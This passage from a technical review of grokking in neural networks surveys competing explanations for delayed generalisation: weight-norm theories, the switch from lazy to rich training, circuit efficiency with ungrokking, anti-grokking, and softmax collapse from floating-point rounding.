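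The results for MLPs conflict as well. The April paper's MLP never generalised on addition modulo 41, whereas in the June paper all 12 runs with that modulus generalised in every clamped condition. Different designs or amounts of data could explain the conflict, but the conflict makes the numerical laws hard to apply beyond the exact settings that produced them. All of these networks are also tiny by current standards, and the largest addition table had only 16,129 entries.

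*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) provides some independent evidence. Lin and Wang changed the weight decay for 500 steps at a time, at many points on the plateau, and then restored it. Across 70 training runs on three small tasks, they continued training from almost 240,000 such changes. Early on the plateau, the changes shifted the time of generalisation in no consistent order. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, a larger increase in weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward and a larger decrease delayed it.

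This supports the view that regularisation sets the pace late in the delay, but in one of the tasks that pace was not tied to a shrinking norm. The network had to decide whether two numbers had the same parity. Its weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation for most of the plateau, and began a steady decline only when the test loss started to improve. Lin and Wang suggest that the training gradient was offsetting the shrinkage from weight decay. Only 105 of 1,000 runs met their requirements for a long plateau and a clear jump, and they analysed the first 30 of those. In their modular addition runs, the norm did fall before generalisation, as *Omnigrok* predicts.

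## The delay as a switch from fixed features to learned features

Networks can grok while their weight norm grows, and two networks with the same norm can take very different times to generalise. In 2023, two groups independently proposed an explanation compatible with both facts. They argued that a network first fits its training data using the features its random starting weights provide, and that the delay is the time it then takes to learn features that suit the task. Features here are the quantities a model computes from an input and combines in a weighted sum to produce an answer. Researchers call training lazy when the features stay fixed and rich when they change.

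### Why large weights make training lazy

Let f(w, x) be the output of a network with weights w for an input x, and let w_0 be its starting weights. For small changes in the weights, the output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w_0, x) + ∇f(w_0, x) · (w − w_0).

Each entry of the gradient ∇f(w_0, x) measures how strongly the output for x responds to one weight. As long as the approximation holds, these entries stay the same, and training only adjusts the coefficients w − w_0 that multiply them. The network is then a linear model with these entries as its features. It can still represent curved functions of x because the features are curved functions of x.

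How such a model generalises depends on the overlap between the features of different inputs,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w_0, x) · ∇f(w_0, x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel. It acts as a measure of similarity, because a training step that raises the output for x also raises the output for x′ in proportion to K(x, x′). Kernel methods predict from such a measure, so a lazy network behaves like a kernel method whose similarity measure comes from its random starting weights.

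A network with a single weight, w, shows why scale matters. Suppose its output is s(w² − 1), where s is the scale, w starts at 1, and the correct answer is 1. The only feature is the gradient of the output with respect to w, which is 2sw. With s = 1, the weight has to grow to about 1.41, so the feature grows by 41% during training. With s = 100, the weight only has to reach about 1.005, so the feature grows by 0.5%.

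Enlarging the starting weight has the same effect. If the output is w² − α² and the weight starts at α = 10, it has to reach about 10.05, again a change of 0.5%. In many networks, such as a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Making the starting weights of such a network α times as large makes training about as lazy as multiplying its output by α^L.

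### A network that groks on a quadratic target

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, built a task for which the initial features are poor but better ones are learnable. The network and its target are

f(x) = (s/N) Σ φ(w_i · x), with φ(h) = h + (q/2)h²

y(x) = ½(β · x)².

Each of the N hidden neurons has its own weight vector w_i. Each input x is a list of D random numbers, and β is a fixed direction that the network has to learn. The output scale s controls how lazy the training is. The number q controls how well the initial features suit the task, since the target is purely quadratic and only the second term of φ is quadratic.

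When the network is wide, its initial kernel is x·x′ + q²(x·x′)², which strongly favours linear functions of the input. A lazy network would need about D²/(2q²) examples to learn the target, or 5,000 if D = 100 and q = 1. A network that can align its neurons with β needs closer to D examples. If the training set size is between these two numbers, only a network that changes its features can generalise, and it groks if it changes them late.

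Kumar and colleagues could follow this process because the test loss of their network splits into three parts. One depends on the overall size of the neurons' weights, one on how badly the neurons line up with β, and one on the strength of the linear part of the output. Early in training, the linear part grew because it helped to fit the training examples. It was useless for a quadratic target, so the test loss rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons began to line up with β, the linear part shrank and the test loss fell.

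The network grokked under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and its weight norm increased, so neither a shrinking norm nor the slingshots of adaptive optimisers can explain the delay. Raising s lengthened the delay, and lowering s removed it. A smaller q also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, apparently because poor initial features forced the network to learn better ones. The network failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalised without a delay with 500.

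The same pattern appeared when Kumar and colleagues changed only the labels. They used random inputs and, as labels, the eigenvectors of the initial kernel, ranked from easiest to hardest for a lazy network to learn. The network learned the 1st without a delay, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th. Poor initial features therefore produce a delay only if there is enough training data to learn better ones.

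They also found grokking with a rising norm on addition modulo 23, using a network with one hidden layer and no weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs by about epoch 2,000 and generalised between epochs 3,000 and 4,000. The quadratic task is the more convincing counterexample to *Omnigrok*, because the delay here is short and the training set covered 90% of the table, leaving only about 53 pairs for testing.

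### Omnigrok's large weights reinterpreted

If large starting weights delay generalisation by making training lazy, other ways of changing how lazy training is should also change the delay. Kumar and colleagues repeated *Omnigrok*'s experiment on handwritten digits, varying the output scale s without changing the starting weights. The delay shortened as s fell and eventually vanished. In the teacher-student task, they could remove or lengthen the delay by varying s. On modular addition, the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues learned with almost no delay at s = 0.15.

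These runs show that the starting norm alone does not determine the delay, but they don't rule out a critical norm. In an L-layer ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the output by s has the same effect on the predictions as multiplying every weight by s^(1/L). A network with a smaller output scale therefore needs larger weights to fit its data, which raises its critical norm. A defender of *Omnigrok* could argue that the delay vanished because the network no longer started above that norm.

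Kumar and colleagues give weight decay a different role, suggesting that it speeds up grokking by pushing the network out of lazy training. Training stays lazy only if the weights move in particular combinations that leave the features unchanged, whereas weight decay shrinks every weight. When they raised the weight decay γ from 1 to 5 in the transformer with s = 0.5, the delay disappeared, and raising s to 1.4 brought it back. They also cite a proof that weight decay changes the kernel at a rate proportional to γ, which would explain why *Omnigrok* found delays inversely proportional to γ.

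Scaling up the targets or scaling down the inputs should also shorten the delay. *Position* (2025) treats all these changes as ways to lower a single ratio, that of the size of the initial weights to the size of the target, and attributes grokking to poor initialisation.

The transformer does not fit the account perfectly. Its training loss soon diverged from that of the linear approximation, so it was not lazy for the whole delay, yet it still grokked. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the switch from lazy to rich training "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism". They give no formula for when the switch happens.

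### A theorem on the timing of the switch

The second group did derive the timing, for networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, considered networks whose output grows by c^L when all weights grow by c. The weights start at α times some fixed values, chosen so that the initial output is zero, and follow gradient flow with a weight decay γ that shrinks as a power of 1/α. For any constant c between 0 and 1, the theorem describes the network shortly before and shortly after the time ln(α)/γ, in the limit of very large α:

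- At time (1 − c) ln(α)/γ, the network makes the same predictions as a kernel method with the initial features. In regression, this is the fit with the smallest coefficients. In classification, it is the linear classifier with the largest margin, meaning that it separates the classes by the widest gap.
- By time (1 + c) ln(α)/γ, the network has reached a candidate for the smallest weights that fit the training data, or in classification for the largest margin at a given weight norm.

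The proof relies on the fact that weight decay at first shrinks the weight vector but hardly changes its direction. At time t the weights are close to α e^(−γt) times the fixed starting values, and the outputs carry a factor of (α e^(−γt))^L. While this factor is large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data, so the features stay almost the same. The factor falls to 1 at t = ln(α)/γ. From then on, fitting the data requires a large change in direction, which changes the features.

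*Omnigrok* predicted the same delay, ln(w_0/w_c)/γ, but interpreted the critical norm differently. Like the commenters on LessWrong, Lyu and colleagues object that a ReLU network can represent the same classifiers at different norms. In their theorem, the norm matters because it determines when the network stops being lazy. Boursier and colleagues later proved that a fast fit is followed by a slow drift towards smaller weights. Their proof describes the same change when the first fit is the lazy one.

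Lyu and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a 97 × 97 multiplication table, scaled down so that all entries are below 1. The model was trained on 5% of the entries and had to predict the rest. Its lazy solution fits the training entries and puts zero everywhere else. The late solution favours matrices of low rank, and a multiplication table has rank 1, the lowest of any nonzero matrix. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0001, the model fitted the training entries in about 10 steps, and the test loss dropped after roughly a million. The formula correctly predicts a long delay, but its estimate of ln(10)/(ηγ), or about 230,000 steps, is too short by a factor of about four.

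The theorem explains why the change can look sudden, since the window between the two times is short compared with the wait before it. It does not cover ReLU networks, because it assumes a smooth output, and it guarantees only candidate solutions, which may not be the best ones. Its sharp transition also depends on weight decay. When Lyu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on modular addition without weight decay, the network still eventually generalised perfectly, but gradually.

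### Why lazy networks fail at modular addition

Both transformers and simpler networks begin by memorising the addition table. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, traced this to the symmetry of the task. A network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its random starting weights favour no symbol over another. Scrambling the names of the numbers would therefore make the table no harder or easier for the network to learn.

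That severely limits a kernel method whose similarity measure is chosen before it sees any data. Given n training examples, its predictions always combine n functions fixed by those examples and the measure. So few functions can approximate only a tiny fraction of the scrambled tables, so the method must do badly on most of them and, by symmetry, on the original table too. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that such a method needs at least a constant fraction of all p² pairs, however large p is. With fewer, its expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. A wide enough network can nevertheless fit its training data while it is still lazy, so it memorises.

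A network that has left lazy training can generalize from a much smaller share of the table. For a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, about p^(5/3) pairs are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, provided that the network fits them with a large margin and none of its weights is large. That number becomes a smaller share of the table as p grows. Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks on 2p^(5/3) pairs, which is 41% of the table for p = 113 and 26% for p = 433, and the networks grokked in both cases.

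Mohamadi and colleagues also measured the kernel directly. In both the simple network and a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW, it barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, and then changed by orders of magnitude more. This seems to conflict with the finding by Kumar and colleagues that their transformer left its linear approximation early, but the two tests differ. Mohamadi and colleagues plotted the absolute size of the change, and on that scale an early change can look small beside a later one even if it was large enough to affect the loss.

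The lower bound has an important limitation, which Mohamadi and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to squared error, and a network can have a large squared error while still giving its highest score to the right answer every time. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for accuracy. They also found that smaller starting weights, which let the network escape lazy training early, removed the gap between training and test accuracy but made the network generalise later.

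### Models with no features to learn

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) showed that a model with fixed features can grok, at least by the measure of grokking that *Omnigrok* used in its teacher-student task. The student is a linear model with d inputs, trained without weight decay to imitate a linear teacher from n random examples. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε.

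Let D be the difference between the student's and the teacher's weights. The test loss is the squared length of D. The training loss weights each direction of D by how much the training inputs vary in that direction. Training shrinks D quickly in directions where the inputs vary a lot and slowly in the others. The error remaining in the slow directions adds little to the training loss but counts fully in the test loss. Late in training, the test loss is therefore larger than the training loss by a constant factor of 1/(1 − √r)², where r = d/n is less than 1.

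Both losses then fall smoothly at the same exponential rate, and accuracy reaches 95% when the corresponding loss falls to ε/4. The training loss gets there first. For a very strict threshold, the delay is

ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

At a learning rate of η = 0.01, this is about 41 steps when there are ten times as many examples as inputs, and about 71,000 when there are only 1.1 times as many. With fewer examples than inputs, the student never generalises fully because it has no weight decay. In the ridge regression of Xu and colleagues, weight decay removes the remaining errors.

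The jump in accuracy comes from the choice of ε, because nothing in the model changes when the test loss crosses the threshold. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump does not mark a move from memorising to understanding. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in *Omnigrok*'s own teacher-student experiment. When they plotted the accuracy of a single run with several thresholds, the run appeared to grok at some but not others, although its training and test losses fell together throughout, so the experiment is weak evidence for any theory of grokking.

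Classification tasks are less open to this objection, because an answer is either right or wrong. On the quadratic task, Kumar and colleagues avoided it by looking only at the losses. The test loss rose while the training loss fell. The term *grokking* thus covers at least two different events, and the switch in features could explain only the one that also appears in the losses.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* reports delays in two further kinds of model. The first is linear regression used as a classifier, with two training examples and artificial starting weights. The useful input started with a weight of 0.0005, and three misleading ones started with weights of 0.9. Validation accuracy lagged behind training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and did not always reach 100% afterwards. This shows that a linear model can be slow to discard bad starting weights, but it is weak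 evidence about ordinary training.

The second is the Gaussian process, which predicts from an example's similarity to the training examples. It grokked from typical starting values. In one task it had to find the parity of 3 bits among 40 inputs, where the rest were noise. Training adjusts the similarity measure itself, for example how quickly similarity fades with distance. This amounts to changing the features, so Gaussian processes are not a clear exception to the feature account.

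Neither model grokked without a penalty on complexity. The paper therefore proposes that a model groks when complicated solutions that fit the data are easier to reach than simple ones, and the penalty then slowly moves the model towards the simple ones. As evidence, it reports that adding random bits to a neural network's inputs lengthened the delay on six arithmetic tasks modulo 7, and that the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. The feature account also predicts a longer delay, since irrelevant inputs make the initial features worse.

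### A kernel machine that updates its features

The lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues applies only to kernel methods whose similarity measure is fixed before any data is used. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) tested a kernel machine that revises its similarity measure as it trains. In each round, the machine fits a kernel predictor to the training examples, then measures how strongly the predictor's output responds to changes in each input direction. It averages these responses over the examples and gives the directions with the strongest response more influence on similarity in the next round.

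This machine groks modular arithmetic. It fits the training data from the first round, but its test accuracy stays near zero for several rounds before rising to 100%. It doesn't use gradient descent, and it has no network weights that could start too large. The predictor fits the training data perfectly in every round, so only the similarity measure can improve.

The experiment is the clearest evidence that gradual feature learning alone can produce a long plateau and a sudden rise in accuracy. It also suggests that explanations that depend on a particular optimiser or on the weight norm are too narrow for modular arithmetic, though it doesn't show that neural networks follow the same steps.

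### Features improve before test accuracy does

A strict version of the account predicts that a network's features stay nearly fixed until test accuracy begins to rise. *Two Speeds of Learning* tested this by separating each network into an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a readout, the final layer that turns those numbers into logits. The tasks were modular addition, composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity.

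The study judged the encoder without relying on the readout by measuring how well the encoder's outputs group inputs with the same answer. It projected the outputs at random into fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary could still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower number means the groups are more robustly separated.

This number fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and network, 20–80% of the total fall on training examples and 5–50% of the fall on test examples came before test accuracy started to rise. Most of these networks therefore did not start learning features suddenly, though those at the low end of the range came close to doing so. Part of the early fall came before the networks had fitted their training data.

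The readout learned faster than the features. Between fitting the training data and generalising, the features matched the pattern of correct answers much better on training examples than on test examples, so updates to the readout mainly improved the fit to the training data. This bias faded as the network generalised, and was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. The delay therefore seems to arise because the readout and the features learn at the same time but at different speeds, rather than one after the other.

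The study found a different result on *Omnigrok*'s digits, where the encoder got worse during the delay. As training went on, a new readout fitted to the encoder's outputs became less accurate, and the groups became harder to separate. With standard starting weights and the full training set, both the deterioration and the delay disappeared. Kumar and colleagues had treated this case as another switch from lazy to rich training, but a network whose representations deteriorate early is already changing its features. The study examined only the last hidden layer, so it can't rule out useful learning in the earlier ones.

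### Why the learned features generalise

Leaving lazy training does not guarantee better predictions. Lyu and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights. Its early solution has the largest margin relative to the L2 norm of the coefficients, while its late solution favours the largest margin relative to their L1 norm and so relies on few inputs.

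They first gave it a task with 100,000 inputs, of which only 3 mattered, and 256 training examples. The early solution needs on the order of 3 × 100,000 examples to generalise, while the late solution needs on the order of 3² × ln(100,000), or about 100. The classifier grokked, as expected from these estimates.

They then drew 32 examples from two groups separated by a wide gap in a random direction, so that the answer depended a little on every input. This time the early solution was the right one, and the classifier first reached 100% test accuracy. After much longer training, its accuracy suddenly dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance level. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking. The same kind of switch occurred in both tasks, which differed only in whether the late solution suited the data.

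The feature account can explain why a network that generalises does so late, but not why the features it learns late are good ones. Mohamadi and colleagues partly explain this for modular addition. They built by hand a network that adds correctly using periodic functions of the inputs, and all of its weights stay small however large the modulus p is. They also proved that any sufficiently wide network of the same design generalises if it fits enough training data with weights that small.

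They could not prove that gradient descent arrives at such a network, although it did in their experiments, with a very small penalty on the largest weight. They also do not know what determines when a network leaves lazy training on this task. Their explanation depends on training favouring small weights among all those that fit the data. *Omnigrok* already included a preference of this kind, and the theory of features does not by itself explain why it should lead to a method for adding instead of a more efficient way of memorising.

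## Circuit efficiency, and networks that lose the ability to generalise

A preference for small weights leads to generalisation only if a general rule needs smaller weights than memorising does. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that this depends on the amount of training data, because memorising each additional example requires larger weights, while a general rule can keep the same weights. They predicted that a network that has grokked would lose its ability to generalise if it was trained further on too few examples, and their experiments confirmed this.

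### Two circuits with different costs

A circuit here is any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into logits. Varma and colleagues assume that a network trained on a task such as modular addition can develop two kinds. A memorising circuit gives the right answers only on the training examples, and a generalising circuit gives them on all examples. The network's logits are the sum of the two circuits' logits.

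A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits with the same weight norm. Training with cross-entropy loss and weight decay γ minimises

cross-entropy loss + (γ/2) × (weight norm)².

Suppose both circuits can produce the same logits on the training examples, but the generalising circuit needs smaller weights to do so. Training can then strengthen the generalising circuit and weaken the memorising one by the same amount. The cross-entropy training loss stays the same, the weight norm falls, and the network becomes more accurate on new examples.

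This explains why a network would change after fitting its training data, but not why it would memorise first. Varma and colleagues therefore also assume that the generalising circuit develops more slowly.

They checked in a small simulation that these assumptions are enough to produce grokking. Both circuits were fixed tables of answers, and training adjusted only their strengths. The memorising table needed twice the norm of the generalising one but had a large head start. It dominated at first, but the generalising table began to grow noticeably at around step 2,500 and then replaced it. When both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. When the generalising table needed the larger norm, the test loss never fell. The simulation shows that the explanation is consistent, but not that real networks contain two such parts.

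### The critical data size

Adding an example to the training set cannot make the best solution more efficient, because a more efficient solution would already have been the best one for the smaller set. If the network doesn't already answer the new example correctly, its parameter norm has to grow to fit it; otherwise nothing has to change. A memorising circuit needs this extra norm for nearly every new example, and a generalising circuit never does.

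Suppose that a generalising circuit needs a squared norm of 300 to produce logits of a certain size, and a memorising circuit needs 1 for each training example. With 100 examples, the memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 100, so it is more efficient. With 900 examples, it needs 900, three times as much as the generalising circuit. The two circuits are equally efficient at 300 examples, which is the critical data size.

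In this account, a network trained on fewer examples than the critical size is not expected to generalise, however long it trains. The critical size should also be the same at any strength of weight decay, because changing the strength scales the penalty on both circuits equally. Weight decay can still affect how long the switch between circuits takes.

Varma and colleagues used addition modulo 113 to test how the parameter norm that each kind of network needs changes with the size of the data set. They trained on random answers to get networks that could only memorise. They used large training sets to get networks that only generalised, and checked that over 95% of the size of these networks' logits came from the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had identified. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger norms as the data set grew, but the generalising networks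 did not. Efficiency also varied a lot with the random starting weights.

These results support the central assumption, though random answers may not be a fair test of how networks memorise real sums. Because a + b equals b + a, a network that memorises real sums can use one stored answer for two pairs. Independent random answers remove that shortcut, which may make memorising look less efficient than it is. In an online discussion of the paper, Shah acknowledged that memorising circuits in networks that grok could differ in a relevant way from those in networks trained on random answers.

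### Ungrokking

The account predicts that a network that has grokked will return to memorising if its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained transformers on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on only a small random subset of them.

With few enough examples, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The main runs used between 390 and 1,494 pairs, or 3% to 12% of the table. With about 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks settled at a test accuracy of around 70%. The test pairs had all been in the original training set, so the networks stopped giving answers they had once been trained to give.

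The training-set size at which accuracy collapsed was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks that involved modular arithmetic or combining permutations. Accuracy fell on many of them, often to nearly zero, and on most the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the theory, because rival explanations gave little reason to expect it. If grokking is only the slow formation of a good representation, a network that already has one should keep it. *Omnigrok* includes a critical data size, but it doesn't explain why a network that fits the smaller training set perfectly would lose its generalising solution.

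### Semi-grokking

When the two circuits are about equally efficient, the theory allows the network either to settle on one of them or to keep a mixture. A mixture should produce a late rise to middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

They trained 200 networks from random starting weights on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, one of them at 83% accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps and then generalised fully. A network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped.

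This is weaker evidence than ungrokking. Only about 3% of the runs ended in the predicted state, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of those would have generalised fully with more training. They suggest that a network may find several generalising circuits in turn, each more efficient and slower to develop than the last.

The simulation's mathematics also leaves semi-grokking in doubt. Let P be the norm that a circuit needs at strength 1, and suppose that its norm at strength w is w^(1/κ) P. Varma and colleagues proved that for κ ≥ 2 all the strength goes to the most efficient circuit, while for κ < 2 each circuit keeps a strength proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). At the simulation's value of κ = 1.2, a circuit with twice the P of another has one eighth of its strength. In a ReLU network without bias terms, κ would be the number of layers, so most networks should end up with a single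 circuit. Shah reported that the measured norms and logits did not appear to follow the assumed power law.

The critical data size also differed between experiments. A network that started from random weights needed around 2,000 examples to reach about 70% accuracy, more than twice as many as the ungrokking runs needed. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical data size is "an oversimplified concept", since the starting point affects which circuits a network learns.

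### Weight norm as a cost

Weight norm is central to both *Omnigrok* and the efficiency account, but its role differs. In *Omnigrok*, the weights have to reach a critical norm. In the efficiency account, each circuit needs a certain amount of weight norm to produce its logits, and the total norm falls because a circuit that needs less replaces one that needs more.

The difference matters for experiments that held the weight norm fixed. Those networks generalised at every norm tested, which is a problem for a theory that places generalising solutions at a particular norm. At a fixed norm, a more efficient circuit still produces larger logits and therefore a lower training loss, so the gradient can favour it. But the efficiency account doesn't explain why generalisation took so much longer at larger norms.

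Varma and colleagues also interpret *Omnigrok*'s experiments on handwritten digits. They expect that efficient generalising circuits exist for images too, but normally develop too quickly for a delay to appear. Larger starting weights would then produce the delay by slowing that development. Shah said in the online discussion that the reason for this slowing was unknown. A commenter suggested that large weights have a lower effective learning rate under the Adam optimiser. Shah replied that this would slow both the memorising and the generalising circuits, though it might widen a difference in speed that was previously too small to notice.

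### Why is the generalising circuit slower?

The theory assumes the difference in speed without explaining it, even for arithmetic. Varma and colleagues list this as an open question, along with the very steep rise in the delay as the training set shrinks. The switch from fixed to learned features may partly explain the difference, since only generalising requires new features.

Later work measured the two speeds separately. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* trained transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division, and on random answers containing the same amount of information. The time to memorise depended on f, the share of the network's estimated storage capacity that the answers would fill:

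time to memorise ≈ 12 e^(11.1f) epochs.

At f = 0.1 this is about 37 epochs, and at f = 0.5 about 3,100. Larger networks also generalised faster, but the time they took to memorise fell more steeply with size. Small networks therefore learned the rule before they could memorise the examples, and had no delay.

Across ten moduli, the network size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The comparison is partly circular because the delay is itself calculated from the time to generalise. Extrapolating the fitted curves provided a stronger test, predicting that no network size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. Consistent grokking still occurred at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199. These results support the assumption that grokking requires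 memorising to be faster than generalising, but they do not explain why generalising is slow.

### Does the critical size depend on the network?

Network size also affects how much data grokking requires. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained transformers of seven widths on addition modulo 113. The widest, at 64 units, reached near-perfect accuracy with about 3,000 examples, while the narrowest, at 32 units, needed about 4,000. They also reproduced semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 examples below these thresholds. The thresholds are based on final accuracy rather than measured efficiency, so they may partly reflect how long the networks trained.

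Huang and colleagues also describe networks too small to memorise the whole training set. Such a network first memorises part of the data and later improves on training and test examples together, usually as its norm rises. Learning the general rule lowers the training loss in this case, so the explanation doesn't require a preference for efficiency. Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for networks that never generalise, whereas Varma and colleagues reserve it for networks that generalise and later stop generalising.

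*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* found that, in very small networks, the share of the data needed for grokking depended more on the number of possible answers than on how the task combined its inputs. A theory of the critical dataset size would have to derive this from how efficient the two circuits are, which the efficiency account doesn't yet do.

Results in Kataria (2026), *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, seem to conflict with the prediction about weight decay. Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division under 384 combinations of settings. With weight decay γ of 1 or above, nearly all grokked within 150,000 steps, but at γ = 0.1 fewer than 60% did. Kataria conjectures that the memorising solution is stable below a critical weight decay of about 1. However, many networks did grok below that value, and others may only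 have needed more time. The ungrokking experiments are a better test of which solution training favours, because those networks had already learned the generalising one.

In the same sweep, doubling the training data cut the time to generalise by about three quarters, while doubling the width cut it by only about a sixth. Kataria tracked the weight norm in 14 runs with a clear delay, and it fell in all of them, typically to 42% of its value at memorisation. Both *Omnigrok* and the efficiency account predict such a fall.

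### Do networks really divide into two circuits?

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found direct signs of competition inside a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. They trained it with weight decay on 1,000 examples to find the parity of 3 bits among 40. At each stage they looked for the smallest group of neurons that could reproduce all the network's predictions, removing neurons with the smallest incoming weights first.

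This group shrank by orders of magnitude as the network generalised, and in five runs it ended up with only six or eight neurons. Their weights grew rapidly just before test accuracy rose, while the weights of most other neurons shrank towards zero. A generalising circuit can therefore grow while the rest of the network decays. Eight neurons would be enough to recognise the eight possible patterns of three bits, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six. They suspect that the trained networks use something similar.

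They also found that the early network is "not exactly memorizing". A transformer trained on modular addition scored above chance on test pairs before it grokked. Its accuracy matched the share of test pairs whose reversed version was in the training set, which suggests that it had learned that order does not matter in addition, but not a full rule for adding. On division, where order does matter, test accuracy stayed near zero.

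Varma and colleagues acknowledge this form of memorising but group it with the other forms. Their explanation of the sharp jump requires that no circuits fall between the two kinds. They estimate the memorising circuit's output by subtracting the rotation method's output from the logits, so the estimate cannot reveal a third mechanism. They also warn that this approach tends to overstate the generalising circuit. Dividing circuits into two kinds is a useful approximation for modular addition but harder to defend for tasks such as language, where they expect many circuits with different speeds and efficiencies.

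### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) notes that networks can grok without any regularisation if the training set is large enough. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay.

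That is plausible for cross-entropy loss, since gradient descent in many networks tends towards solutions with a large margin relative to their weight norm, which is close to what efficiency means. It is less convincing for squared-error loss, which does not keep increasing the logits. Some of the networks that grokked while their norm grew used squared error and no weight decay, so the theory does not cover them.

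### Anti-grokking

Networks can also lose the ability to generalise even if their training data stay the same. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, call this anti-grokking. They repeated *Omnigrok*'s experiment on 1,000 handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times the standard size, but removed weight decay and trained for 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps, then dropped to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect and the weight norm kept growing.

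In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) report a similar decline in a transformer trained on modular addition, from an average of 97% to 68%. They describe these declines as a collapse to chance, which overstates them, since chance is 10% for digits and below 1% for addition modulo 113.

Ungrokking happens under weight decay when the training set is made too small. Anti-grokking can happen without any change to the data, and on the digits a weight decay of 0.01 reduced it to a slight decline. The efficiency account does not predict anti-grokking, because it includes no penalty for inefficient circuits when there is no weight decay. The collapse is also evidence against the idea that gradient descent reliably favours efficient solutions without weight decay.

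Prakash and Martin link the decline to a few extremely large weights. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern, and compared the shuffled matrix's spectrum with that of a random matrix. Values far outside the random range, which they call correlation traps, must come from the sizes of the weights and not their arrangement. On both tasks, they found no traps before the decline and several afterwards. On the digits, traps also appeared with weight decay, although accuracy barely fell. Traps are therefore not enough to cause a collapse, and Prakash and Martin did not test whether removing them would restore accuracy.

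The addition network's logits still contained the same three rotation speeds as at its peak, so it had not simply lost its method. But the share of the embedding's variation at those speeds had fallen from about 89% to 12%.

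## Rounding errors in the loss as a cause of the delay

Networks trained with cross-entropy on small data sets often fail to generalise without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (January 2025), Lucas Prieto and three colleagues at Imperial College London trace this failure to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. After a network has fitted its training data, its logits keep growing until the computer rounds the training loss to exactly zero, and the network stops improving. Prieto and his colleagues also blame this growth for the delay in networks that do generalise.

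### How the loss becomes exactly zero

Most neural networks compute their loss with 32-bit numbers, which hold 24 significant binary digits. The smallest such number above 1 is about 1.00000012. When the computer adds 1 and a positive number smaller than half the gap between these two values, or about 0.00000006, the result rounds to 1.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of a network with three possible answers and logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, first subtracts the largest logit from all three to avoid enormous numbers. This leaves 0, −18 and −18, whose exponentials are 1, 0.000000015 and 0.000000015. Their sum is 1.00000003, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The correct answer therefore gets a probability of 1, and the loss is −ln 1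 = 0. With logits of 8, −8 and −8, the rounded sum would still be above 1, so the loss would be above zero.

What matters is how far the correct logit z_t is above all the others combined, which Barron and colleagues call the margin:

m = z_t − ln(sum of e^(z_k) over the wrong answers k).

*Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) shows that the loss becomes zero once m exceeds b ln 2, where b is the number of significant binary digits. This limit is 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers.

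The gradient for the correct logit is its probability minus 1, so it becomes zero too, and training no longer pushes that logit up. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong logits still receive tiny gradients, so the weights can keep changing. To test whether losing the correct logit's gradient is enough to stop progress, the researchers removed it from a network that was in the middle of generalising, and the network stopped improving.

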